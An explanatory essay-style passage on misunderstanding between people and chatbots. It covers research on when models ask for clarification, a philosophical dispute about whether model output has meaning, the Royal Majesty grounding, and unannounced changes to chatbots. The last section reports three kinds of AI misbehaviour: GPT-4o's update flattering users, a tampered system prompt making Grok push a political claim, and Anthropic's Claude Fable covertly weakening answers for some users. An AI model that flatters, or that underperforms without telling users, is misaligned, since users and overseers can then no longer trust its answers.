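Shaikh and colleagues trace part of the problem to preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards the answers that raters prefer. A rater comparing single replies may well choose the one that does the task without asking questions first. Their results for one model, Mistral, are mixed. In the emotional support conversations, preference training reduced its follow-up questions from 20% of messages to 16%, but its acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19% and its few clarification requests became slightly more frequent. It also agreed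 less with the human supporters about where to use each of the three, though the margins of error overlap. A prompt intended to correct GPT-3.5 raised its follow-up questions to 42% of messages, well above the human supporters' 28%.

That experiment put a model into conversations that people had written for each other. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) instead studied real conversations between people and chatbots. They labelled English conversations from WildChat and Bing Chat, two logs of chats with OpenAI models, and compared them with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person played the assistant.

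The chatbots asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while their users did so in 6%. Users also asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots. The chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. The extra material can cover several possible readings of a request without settling which one is right. The chatbots also gave many acknowledgements, which are no more informative than Bea's "mm hm".

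Shaikh and colleagues conclude from these numbers that language models are three times less likely than humans to ask for clarification. But this compares assistants with users, who have a different job. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also asked in only 2% of their turns. Better evidence of a problem is that users corrected the chatbot or restated their request in about 23% of their turns, compared with 7% when the assistant was human. The tasks in the collections differ, so the assistant may not account for the whole gap. Among WildChat users with more than one session, 10.7% of sessions began with a repeat or correction of a request from the previous half hour.

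Corrections and restatements also tended to cluster. A user's turn in WildChat had a 12% chance of being one or the other, and this rose to 30% if the user's previous turn had been one. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as early failures leading to later ones. Some of the increase must also reflect task difficulty, since a request that is hard to get right once is likely to go wrong again.

### When asking has a price

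Assistants can also ask too many questions. If someone asks for a third red block and then "another", the question "What colour?" is a nuisance. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge when a question is worth asking. The model receives written instructions for building with coloured blocks, and in 12 of every 20 the speaker leaves out a colour or a number. The natural assumption is that the missing detail matches the structure just built. This is always correct for a speaker called Pragmatic Pia, but wrong in 8 cases out of 12 for one called Literal Lisa. After each attempt, the model is told what the speaker wanted, so it can work out which speaker the assumption suits.

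A correct structure earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. A question costs 5 points and always gets a correct answer. If the natural assumption is right with probability *p*, acting on it earns on average

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

while asking first and then building correctly earns 5. Asking therefore pays when *p* is below 0.75. For Pia *p* is 1 and for Lisa it is one third, so the best policy is to ask Lisa every time something is missing and never to ask Pia.

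The table shows average results for three models released in 2025. The points are calculated here from the published averages, for a session of 20 instructions from each speaker. The last two rows show the points two simple policies would score if the builder made no other mistakes.

| Builder | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures | Points (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
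| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |
| Never ask, always assume a match | 0 | 0 | 80% | 240 |
| Ask only Lisa, whenever something is missing | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |

Every model did worse than a builder who never asked anything and always assumed a match. No builder could reach 340 in practice, because it takes a few mistakes to discover what Lisa is like, but the models could still have done much better. GPT-5.1 asked almost nothing, while Gemini asked about practically every gap and lost nearly 60 points on unnecessary questions to Pia.

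GPT-5.1's silence is odd, because in a separate experiment it treated Lisa as less reliable than Pia. There the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 instead of asking questions. On incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower for Lisa than for Pia, the largest difference among the three models. Claude's differed by only 0.1. At the end, all the models wrongly commented that Lisa left out information more often than Pia. Both left it out equally often, but they differed in whether the missing part could be inferred.

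Half of the participants never asked a question. The others asked on 37% of trials with Lisa and 28% with Pia, even though nobody answered them. They adjusted their questioning somewhat to the speaker, which the models hardly did.

How readily a model asks for clarification depends heavily on the price of a question, so no single figure can express it. When questions were free in a pilot, the models asked one at almost every gap. The test was easier than a silent context change in one respect, because a message announced when the speaker changed. Even with that notice, Gemini's distrust of Lisa partly carried over to Pia in the confidence experiment. Newer models may do better.

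### Whether there is a meaning to misread

When Tom misread Maya's text, he missed what she meant. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot's answer has a comparable meaning for a reader to miss. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that it doesn't, because words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and language models lack such intentions.

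Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the claim about intentions with ambiguous sentences. Suppose Sita mistakes an object stuck in a window for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a sports bat and assumes she means that kind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she has said something false. If so, what she said depended on what she had in mind, even though her listeners had good reason to understand something else.

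They then extend the point to words in general. Words are connected to things by convention, not by their shape, and conventions vary. A "boot" can be part of a car in Britain but is footwear in Canada, and the speaker's intention determines which convention applies. The intention needn't be conscious. It is enough that a thought about the animal, not the equipment, led Sita to speak.

The models' software cuts text into fragments that often don't correspond to words, and it gives a fragment the same numerical code whatever it means in the sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that, given its training, a model that intends anything intends to predict the next fragment. The code for "bat" does start out the same in every sentence, but later layers of the network combine it with the codes of the surrounding words, so the model's internal activity differs between a text about caves and one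 about cricket. The shared code is therefore a poor reason for thinking that a model can't separate the two senses, though this doesn't establish that a model intends to refer to anything.

Their opponents look for meaning in how a community uses its words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a version by Mandelkern and Linzen, in which Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Although she knows nothing else about Peano, she has said something false about him, because she got the name from people who use it for him. A language model also gets its words from text with a history of use, so perhaps its words refer in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that to borrow a name, a speaker must intend to keep its reference. The philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives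 it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor.

Another reply compares the model to a photocopier. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has a meaning although the copier intends nothing, and Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a model's output may similarly derive meaning from the text it was trained on. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that the photocopy has meaning, because it preserves what Carson wrote, but they deny that the model's output gets meaning in this way. They argue that if English words had meant something different but had occurred in the same patterns, training would have produced the same model and output. That is true, but a photocopier would also produce the same marks whatever Carson's words had meant. The more important difference is that the copier reproduces sentences that somebody wrote and meant, while the model often produces sentences that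 nobody has written before.

Conversational norms are another reason to think that output can have a shared meaning. *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context* (Sterken and Kirkpatrick, 2025) describes how the question under discussion guides interpretation. When people are deciding where to eat, "My knee is hurting" is a request for somewhere close. Similarly, if a user asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot's answer mentions a bat, any competent reader can tell from the question that the bat is an animal. Sita's case shows that a speaker's intention can override the reading that fits the situation, but the situation may still settle the meaning when there is no such intention. Where the situation leaves a word ambiguous, as it may with "boot", both sides could agree that the output has no definite meaning.

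Hattiangadi and Schoubye also think that the user should read "bat" as the animal, but for a different reason. They think readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote the text, and so give it an "ersatz" meaning, which is often a good way to learn something true. Reading "bat" as sports equipment would not strictly be a misunderstanding, since there was nothing to understand, but it would be a poor choice for someone who wants to learn about mammals. If they are right, Abbaschian's definition of misunderstanding, which requires an intended meaning, doesn't apply to chatbots. If meaning instead comes from shared use and norms, a reader can misunderstand a chatbot's words in the ordinary sense, as with any other text.

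Carol's mistake doesn't depend on who is right. Xerox's designers wrote "Remove the original", so it had a meaning even by Hattiangadi and Schoubye's standard. She understood the words but was wrong about why they had appeared. A message can be evidence of a machine's state without anyone intending it, as a wet pavement is evidence of rain, and a reader with wrong assumptions about the machine will draw the wrong conclusion from it.

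The dispute affects what a reader can learn by asking. If Tom had asked Maya what she meant by "Done", she could have told him, because she had meant something by it. When a user asks a chatbot what it meant, the model computes a new answer from the text in its context window. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the chatbot had no earlier intention for that answer to report. On the rival view, the answer may be a good interpretation of the earlier words, but it comes from the same source and can rest on the same mistake, so it isn't an independent check.

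## The Royal Majesty: a position display that changed its source

Carol could see that the copier's display had changed, even though she misunderstood why. On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the main displays gave no sign when the source of their figures changed. On the night of 10 June 1995, the ship ran aground on Rose and Crown Shoal, about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. Her officers thought she was 17 miles further east, in the shipping lane to Boston. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. (Miles here are nautical miles of 1,852 metres, and a knot is one nautical mile per hour.)

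### An hour out of Bermuda

*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the voyage from the officers' testimony and the ship's records. The ship left Bermuda at about noon on 9 June. The officers took their position from a GPS receiver, which calculated latitude and longitude from satellite signals to within about 100 metres. The cable to its antenna ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge. At 12:52, the connection at the antenna separated enough to cut off the signal. The signal returned briefly at 13:09 but was permanently lost by 13:12. The NTSB couldn't establish whether the cause was someone tripping over the cable, damage during maintenance or something else.

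The receiver then switched automatically to *dead reckoning*, a method of navigation much older than satellites. It starts from the last known position and works out where the ship should be now:

new position = old position + velocity × time

The velocity came from the ship's compass and speed log. Dead reckoning does not account for wind and current pushing the ship sideways, so its errors accumulate until someone determines the position by other means. Raytheon had designed the receiver in the 1980s, before the satellite system was fully operational, when such an estimate was a reasonable stopgap.

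The receiver did signal the change. It chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch alarm, and its small screen showed "SOL", meaning that it had no satellite solution, and "DR", for dead reckoning. These marks stayed on the screen for the rest of the voyage, but *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) points out that they were about one-sixth the size of the position figures. The receiver was also in the chart room, behind the main console. It could operate a loud external alarm, but the installer hadn't connected one. The officers testified that they knew what the marks meant but hadn't seen them on this trip.

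A device on the rear wall of the bridge also printed the course and speed supplied by the receiver. After the signal failed, it printed courses of 197° and 0° for the rest of the voyage, while the ship was heading about 336°. The NTSB later used this printout to determine when the signal failed. Anyone who had compared the printed course with the compass on the first afternoon would have seen that something was wrong.

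### Why the autopilot raised no alarm

The autopilot, made by another company, STN Atlas, steered by the receiver's positions and also used them to place the ship on a radar map. Degani's chapter *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty*, in his book *Taming HAL*, gives a simplified version of the messages the receiver sent to the autopilot. Before the failure, each message consisted of the label "GPS", the time, the latitude and longitude, and the word "valid". Afterwards the last word was "invalid", but the label was still "GPS".

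STN Atlas had not programmed the autopilot to read the last word. Its designers expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blanks, stop sending or repeat the same position. Raytheon's designers expected any machine connected to their receiver to check whether the data were valid. The industry's data standard had no code for a receiver that had switched to dead reckoning, so each company relied on its own assumption. The engineers lacked common ground, and the autopilot's software continued to treat dead-reckoned positions as satellite positions.

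A second safeguard was meant to catch bad positions however they were labelled. The autopilot estimated the ship's position by dead reckoning and sounded an alarm if its estimate differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. This comparison could reveal errors while the receiver was using satellites. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both machines were doing the same calculation with the same compass and speed readings, so their positions matched however far the ship had drifted.

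This check might have failed even with separate instruments. The autopilot restarted its estimate from each position it accepted, and a drift of half a knot is only about 15 metres a minute. If the restarts were less than 13 minutes apart, the difference would never have reached 200 metres. The alarm was suited to sudden jumps, and the crew had learned to rely on it for those. Before the cruise line moved the antenna in February 1995, brief losses of signal had made the radar map jump and usually set off the alarm, so the officers came to associate bad GPS data with a jumping map. A steady map and a silent alarm therefore reassured them, although, like Maya's unvarying "Done", both were just as likely after this kind of failure as before it.

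### Half a mile an hour

The ship drifted sideways about 17 miles in the 33 hours between the final loss of signal and the grounding, or roughly half a mile an hour. The NTSB estimated that the wind, which averaged 16 knots from the east-north-east, could have produced a current of 0.32 knots. The wind's push on the ship's tall sides would have contributed to the rest of the drift. At the ship's average speed of nearly 19 knots, the drift changed the direction of travel by only about a degree and a half.

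An error growing this slowly caused no lurch or sudden change of course. For the first two hours it was no more than a mile, and the navigator expected GPS and his other position receiver to differ by up to that much near Bermuda. But the hourly positions on the chart would have looked right even with a much larger error. The autopilot was steering to keep the estimated position on the planned line, and the officers were copying that estimate onto the chart, so every mark fell on the line.

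### The checks that evening

The master (captain) required his officers to plot the ship's position by hand every hour. They took the position from the GPS, so the plot could reveal a copying mistake but not a fault in the receiver. A position from a landmark or a second receiver would have been a useful check.

At 18:45 on the second day, the chief officer saw an object on the radar about 7 miles ahead, off the port bow. He was expecting a buoy called BA, which marked the entrance to the Boston lanes, and the object appeared exactly where the radar map showed BA. The ship passed it at about 19:20, 1.5 miles to port, but he couldn't identify it by eye because of glare from the setting sun. When the master telephoned to ask about the buoy, the chief officer said that they had passed it and that he had detected it on radar. He didn't mention the glare, and the master didn't ask whether he had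 seen it.

It was probably a different buoy, AR, which lay about 15 miles west-south-west of BA. By then the ship was about the same distance from her displayed position, in roughly the same direction, so AR's echo appeared on the screen close to the mark for BA. If the signal had failed six hours later, the error would have been about 3 miles smaller and the echo would have appeared some 3 miles from the mark. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that the chief officer believed he had checked his position by two independent means. The echo was independent of the GPS, but he had identified it by its place on a map that the GPS positioned. Identifying the buoy by sight would have made the check independent.

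The second officer took over at 20:00 and reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6. At about 20:30 a lookout reported a yellow light to port, and soon afterwards both lookouts reported high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, normally out of sight from the shipping lanes. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing further. When the master came to the bridge shortly afterwards, nobody told him about the lights.

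At about the same time, two fishing boats tried to radio a "cruise boat". Between calls in English, their crews remarked to each other in Portuguese that the ship was in the wrong place. One call included the ship's position, but an officer who trusted the GPS would have concluded that the call was for another ship, because the GPS showed his own some 17 miles away. The NTSB couldn't establish whether he heard the call, and thought it reasonable that he didn't respond.

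The second officer did not see the next buoy in the lane, BB. When the master telephoned at about 21:45 to ask whether he had seen it, he said yes, and he gave the same answer when the master came to the bridge at 22:00. He testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had failed to pick up the buoy. He had inferred from the GPS that the ship had passed the buoy, but reported this as a sighting. The master looked at the chart and the radar map, which agreed with this report, and left at about 22:10.

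A few minutes later the port lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer again acknowledged the report but did not act on it. At 22:20 the ship veered unexpectedly. The master ran to the bridge, switched on the other radar at 12-mile range and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard right turn, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could carry it out.

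The depth sounder's alarm was normally set to go off when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but someone had left it at zero, the setting used in harbour. The NTSB found that the usual setting, or a look at the depth reading on the console, might have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

### The testimony about Loran-C

The ship had a Loran-C receiver next to its GPS receiver. Loran-C, a navigation system that used radio stations on land, was less accurate than GPS near Bermuda but good near the US coast. After the grounding, the Loran-C receiver showed the ship's actual position, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had malfunctioned during the voyage.

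The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS and Loran-C receivers when he plotted the 17:00 and 18:00 positions. He said that both times Loran-C put the ship about a mile south-east of the GPS position. His account is very hard to reconcile with the drift. By 17:00 the ship was about 14 miles from her intended route, according to *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty*, and a working Loran-C receiver should have put her well to the west of the GPS position.

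The NTSB recorded his testimony and noted that he and the navigator both said they had compared the receivers periodically. It reasoned that officers who did this regularly should have noticed the growing difference, and concluded that nobody was making deliberate cross-checks. It did not call the chief officer's account false or explain how he could have arrived at the figure of one mile.

Lützhöft and Dekker argue that the discrepancy would have been hard to see in two rows of figures without plotting both positions on a chart. Calculations by Jim Austin, a former naval navigator, in Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* support this. He calculates that the latitudes never differed by more than about 5 minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree), while the longitudes eventually differed by about 25. An officer who glanced mainly at the latitudes could have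 thought the receivers more or less agreed. This might explain how someone missed the error, but not why he remembered a specific distance in the wrong direction. In any case, a difference of one mile was nearly four times the 500 metres the navigator said he would expect close to the US coast.

The second officer didn't compare the GPS and Loran-C receivers. He regarded Loran-C as a backup if the GPS failed, but without a comparison he had little chance of finding out that it had failed. Loran-C didn't need to be as accurate as GPS for this purpose, because a receiver with an error of half a mile is accurate enough to reveal an error of 14 miles.

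### One source, several displays

By the evening, the officers had a good deal of apparent confirmation, and nearly all of it came from the GPS receiver.

| What they could consult | Where it came from | What it indicated that evening |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly positions on the chart | GPS receiver | On course |
| Ship's place on the radar map | GPS receiver | On course |
| Position alarm | GPS receiver, plus the compass and speed log it was using | No fault |
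| Second officer's report of buoy BB | GPS receiver | On course |
| Loran-C | Radio stations on land | True position |
| Depth sounder | Echoes from the seabed | Water too shallow for the lane |
| Lookouts | Direct sight | Unexpected lights, then discoloured water |

Suppose a receiver has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of being badly wrong on a voyage. If it feeds three displays, the chance that all three are wrong is still 1%. If each display has its own receiver, and the receivers' faults are unrelated, the chance falls to 0.01³, or one in a million. Checking a second display fed by the same receiver can reveal a broken screen, but not a wrong position.

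People can repeat a single source in the same way. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that the officers may have taken the master's visits as approval, since he spent several minutes checking the ship's progress and corrected nothing. Their reports about the buoys reassured him. Each side treated the other's confidence as further evidence, although both were relying on the GPS.

### Crew or equipment

The NTSB gave four probable causes: the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system, the cruise line's failure to train them adequately, deficiencies in the system's design and operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course. It also blamed inadequate international standards for training and for designing, installing and testing such systems.

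Austin unfairly complains in Professional Mariner that the NTSB concentrated on automation and almost ignored basic navigation. The list begins and ends with the officers' conduct, and the report discusses their missed checks at length. He is more convincing when he says that any one of several routine practices, such as plotting the Loran-C position, would have alerted the officers.

Lützhöft and Dekker argue that the NTSB blames the officers for missing warnings that are obvious only to someone who knows how the voyage ended. This is largely convincing for the first 30 hours, when the ship behaved normally, the only marks were in another room, and the officers had no reason to expect a total loss of signal. But Lützhöft and Dekker go too far when they say there were no warnings at all. The second officer knew that he hadn't seen buoy BB, and the master's orders required him to report it.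 Lützhöft and Dekker suggest he thought of the missing buoy as a minor anomaly. That may explain why he wasn't alarmed, but it doesn't excuse his telling the master that he had seen it, when a truthful answer would have given the master a reason to check.

Design mattered more than the officers' conduct at the beginning, but less at the end. Improving the design should take priority in preventing another such accident, because a loud alarm connected to the receiver could have exposed the fault within an hour or so of leaving Bermuda, even if nobody suspected one.

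The NTSB recommended that receivers show which method they are using and that critical alarms continue until someone turns them off. It asked STN Atlas to build systems that compare positions from several independent receivers and alert the crew to a change of source or mode. It also wanted manufacturers and operators to work out in advance what would happen if each component failed. It recommended that crews receive formal training and use more than one source of position.

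The data standard later gained a code for how a position was obtained, in which "E" means an estimated, or dead-reckoned, position. The documentation of GPSD, a program that reads data from GPS receivers, attributes this addition to the needs of the US aviation regulator, so it may have had nothing to do with the grounding. In Trimble's *NMEA-0183 message*, a manufacturer's guide to one current format, an estimated position also has the status "not valid". An autopilot that ignored the old warning could also ignore the code and the status, unless its designers programmed it to read them.

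A clear label for the crew might not be enough either. Lützhöft and Dekker argue that a message such as "I am now in DR mode" doesn't give people the common ground they need to work with a machine. They want displays that highlight changes and help the crew anticipate what comes next. On the *Royal Majesty*, the radar map could have drawn a circle of possible positions around the ship, widening by half a mile every hour since the last satellite fix. By the time the chief officer was looking for buoy BA, the circle would have had a 15-mile radius and included the water around buoy AR.

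## ChatGPT and Grok in spring 2025: the same name after a hidden change

After the *Royal Majesty* lost its satellite signal, the receiver kept labelling its messages "GPS". A chatbot's name can also stay the same when the system behind it changes. "ChatGPT" and "Grok" are product names. Each product uses a language model, whose weights the company can retrain, and a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the company's software places in the context window before the user's words. Users don't normally see the system prompt. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the weights behind ChatGPT. In May, somebody changed the system prompt behind Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

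### The update that flattered people

In spring 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, launched in May 2024. By early May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, all under the same name. It began rolling out the update discussed here on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions better use of memory, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds", but nothing that would have led a user to take the model's praise less seriously.

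But the new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised virtually any idea a user put to it. According to OpenAI's 2 May review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The review traces the problem to reinforcement learning. OpenAI scores a model's practice answers with several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals determine what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

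A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the flattering answer gets the higher total when

0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* > 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w*

which is true for any *w* above about 0.29. Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.35 would therefore reverse which answer the training favours, although the main signal still counts for more than approval.

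OpenAI didn't give the real weights in its review, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company thinks that together they may have caused the problem.

### Tests passed, and testers' unease

Before the launch, OpenAI ran a broad set of automatic tests on the model, including tests of its behaviour, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

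OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those with the new model seemed to like it. But such tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which OpenAI had just added to the training. If training on people's approval teaches a model to flatter them, their approval is a poor way to detect the flattery. The position alarm on the *Royal Majesty* had a similar weakness, since it compared two estimates based on the same compass and speed log.

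Before each release, OpenAI's expert testers spend time talking to the new model. Some of them said that the updated GPT-4o's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, even though its measurements were positive. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

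The testers' unease looks decisive in hindsight, but OpenAI doesn't report how often testers feel uneasy about models that turn out to be fine, so it's hard to judge how much weight the unease deserved at the time. It was still a reason to investigate before launching, because the testers' impressions from talking with the model were the only evidence that didn't come from a fixed test or a count of users' approval.

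OpenAI spent the weekend watching early usage and feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it first, and The Decoder (2025) reported on 29 April that paying users were due to follow later that day. Within six days, someone using ChatGPT could have talked to the old model, the new one, the new one with corrective instructions, and the old one again, all under the name GPT-4o.

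### What the praise was worth

Suppose Ruth runs a small business and asks ChatGPT about her ideas for it, 30% of which are good. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Good ideas that ChatGPT praises | 80% | 98% |
| Weak ideas that ChatGPT praises | 20% | 90% |
| All ideas that it praises | 38% | 92% |
| Chance that a praised idea is good | 63% | 32% |

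Before the update, a good idea was four times as likely to be praised as a weak one, so praise raised the chance that an idea was good from 30% to 63%. Afterwards, a good idea was only 1.09 times as likely to be praised, so praise raised the chance from 30% to just 32%. Ruth hasn't heard of any change and still reads praise as she did in March, so she gives a praised idea a 63% chance of being good, about twice the correct figure.

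Criticism from the new model would still be useful, because an idea it criticised would have about an 8% chance of being good, compared with 10% before the change. But the new model would criticise only 8% of Ruth's ideas, down from 62%.

One compliment gives Ruth hardly any reason to suspect the model. If she thinks there is a 2% chance that it has changed, praise for one new idea raises this to about 5%. A long run of praise should make her more suspicious. With her usual mix of ideas, the chance of ten compliments in a row is about 1 in 16,000 from the old model and 45% from the new one. But she can also explain the run by supposing that her ideas have improved, which is much more pleasant to believe. This explanation fits the evidence tolerably well, since the old model would praise all of ten good ideas about 11% of the time.

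### Grok and the subject nobody had raised

People can ask Grok questions in public threads on X, the social network that xAI owns. In mid-May 2025, someone who asked why business software is hard to replace might have received a reply about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim largely without evidence. The replies were coherent and cited statistics on murders of farmers, but they appeared in threads unrelated to South Africa, race or politics.

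xAI explained itself the next day in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, the company said, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever did it had got round the company's review of prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where the public could examine and comment on every change. It also promised further checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

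In its statement, the company didn't name the person responsible or give the text of the change, so outsiders had to rely on its account of the cause. But a prompt change fits the symptoms well, because the model receives the same instructions with every question, whatever its subject.

Some users asked Grok about the change. One got the answer that "some rogue employee at xAI" had altered its prompts, and a journalist got the answer that Musk was unlikely to be the culprit. Grok had no way to investigate who had edited its prompt. It could have produced these answers from xAI's statement or from posts about the incident, so they added nothing to what people already knew.

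### An odd reply and a pleasant one

A reply about South Africa to a question about software is strong evidence that something has changed. Suppose such a reply appears once in 10,000 answers under the ordinary prompt and once in five under the altered one. A single one would raise the probability of a change from 2% to about 98%, whereas one compliment to Ruth would raise it only to 5%. These figures are also invented, but no plausible figures would make the two kinds of message equally informative.

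Grok's answers were also public. Aric Toler, a journalist at The New York Times, could scroll through its replies and see the same subject come up repeatedly. ChatGPT's users each saw only their own conversations, where a compliment looked like a judgment of one idea. To see that the model was praising nearly everything, people had to compare conversations or give it a plainly bad idea.

People noticed the change to Grok only because it affected conversations that had nothing to do with South Africa. The prescribed response was most likely to mislead people who had asked about South Africa. If the bot had given it only to them, they would have received a fluent, relevant answer, and few would have had any reason to suspect an instruction behind it.

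Missing material can be just as hard to spot. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, reports that an earlier unauthorised change, in February 2025, led Grok to censor political material. Around that time, users noticed that Grok seemed to play down criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. Readers could learn something from the missing criticisms only if they already knew which ones to expect.

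### What companies disclosed in 2026

After the flattery episode, OpenAI admitted that it hadn't proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It also admitted that its release notes hadn't contained enough information, and promised to announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations. Its notes had sometimes been almost empty. For example, the 5 November 2024 note for GPT-4o mini records an update without describing what it did.

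The 2026 notes are more informative, but they read mostly like advertisements. OpenAI updated its "Instant" models on 10 February, 16 March and 28 May, and described the answers as more measured, less likely to end with a teaser and easier to read. None of those three entries lists a known limitation. On 22 January, the company announced that it had changed GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make the model more conversational, without giving the wording.

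One entry does disclose a mistake. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a problem at two of its settings, because users seemed to prefer faster answers. It also unintentionally reduced the time for the "Extended" setting, and corrected this on 4 February. For 25 days, people who chose Extended for harder questions got less thinking time than before under the same label.

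Companies also switch between models during a conversation. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that could send messages about sensitive or emotional subjects to a different model and then return to the usual one. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that ChatGPT would say which model was active "when asked" (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to The Decoder, the switch became obvious only if the user asked. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that paying users who reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking would get answers from the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, which they could not select from the menu.

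Asking a model which version it is makes sense, but its answer depends on the information the company has given it. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a published system prompt dated 9 November, includes the sentence "The currently selected version of Claude is Claude Opus 5." A model that repeats this sentence is right only if the company's software keeps the sentence up to date.

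When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose to enforce most of the model's restrictions by visibly switching to another model. Requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology could go to Claude Opus 4.8, which was less capable. Anthropic expected this to happen in less than 5% of sessions. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's promise to inform users each time.

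It treated requests for help with developing leading language models differently. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable would still answer them, but with "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" that the user couldn't see. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and argued that the restriction kept it from helping the developers most willing to break its terms. Critics objected that a tool should either do what people ask or openly refuse. A researcher who received a weakened answer could have concluded that her problem was harder than it was, or that her approach was bad. Anthropic later told Fortune that it would make these safeguards visible too.

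Of the nine AI companies that the Future of Life Institute compared, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, only Anthropic and xAI published their system prompts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and three Chinese companies did not.

xAI had kept its promise to publish, but its published prompts weren't a reliable guide to what Grok was using. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic replies, and xAI blamed another faulty change. The prompt text it quoted in its explanation included an instruction not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison found no such line in the history of the published prompts. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, suggested that xAI should make the public copy update automatically whenever a new prompt went into use, because its manual process was clearly inadequate. When the Future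 of Life Institute looked in 2026, the most recent update was from December 2025. Either the prompts hadn't changed for about half a year or the public copy was out of date, and a visitor to the page couldn't tell which.

Anthropic's disclosure is better but also partial. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that for current models the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. Anthropic keeps dated copies, so outsiders can compare them line by line. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, describes a program that checks for changes every day. His records include a change to Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt on 18 January 2026, three months after the original prompt, with no change in the model's name. He also found that Fable 5.1 could describe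 rules for ending an abusive conversation that weren't in its published prompt. The model attributed them to extra blocks of instructions that depend on which features are on.

### Fixed versions and repeated questions

Developers who build software on a model connect to it through an *API*, an interface for programs, which sometimes lets them choose a fixed version. In March 2025, OpenAI offered its newest GPT-4o in the API as "chatgpt-4o-latest". This name pointed to whatever version was newest, so developers who used it switched versions whenever OpenAI did. OpenAI planned to add the improvements some weeks later to a model labeled with a date, and developers who used a dated model could decide when to move to a new one.

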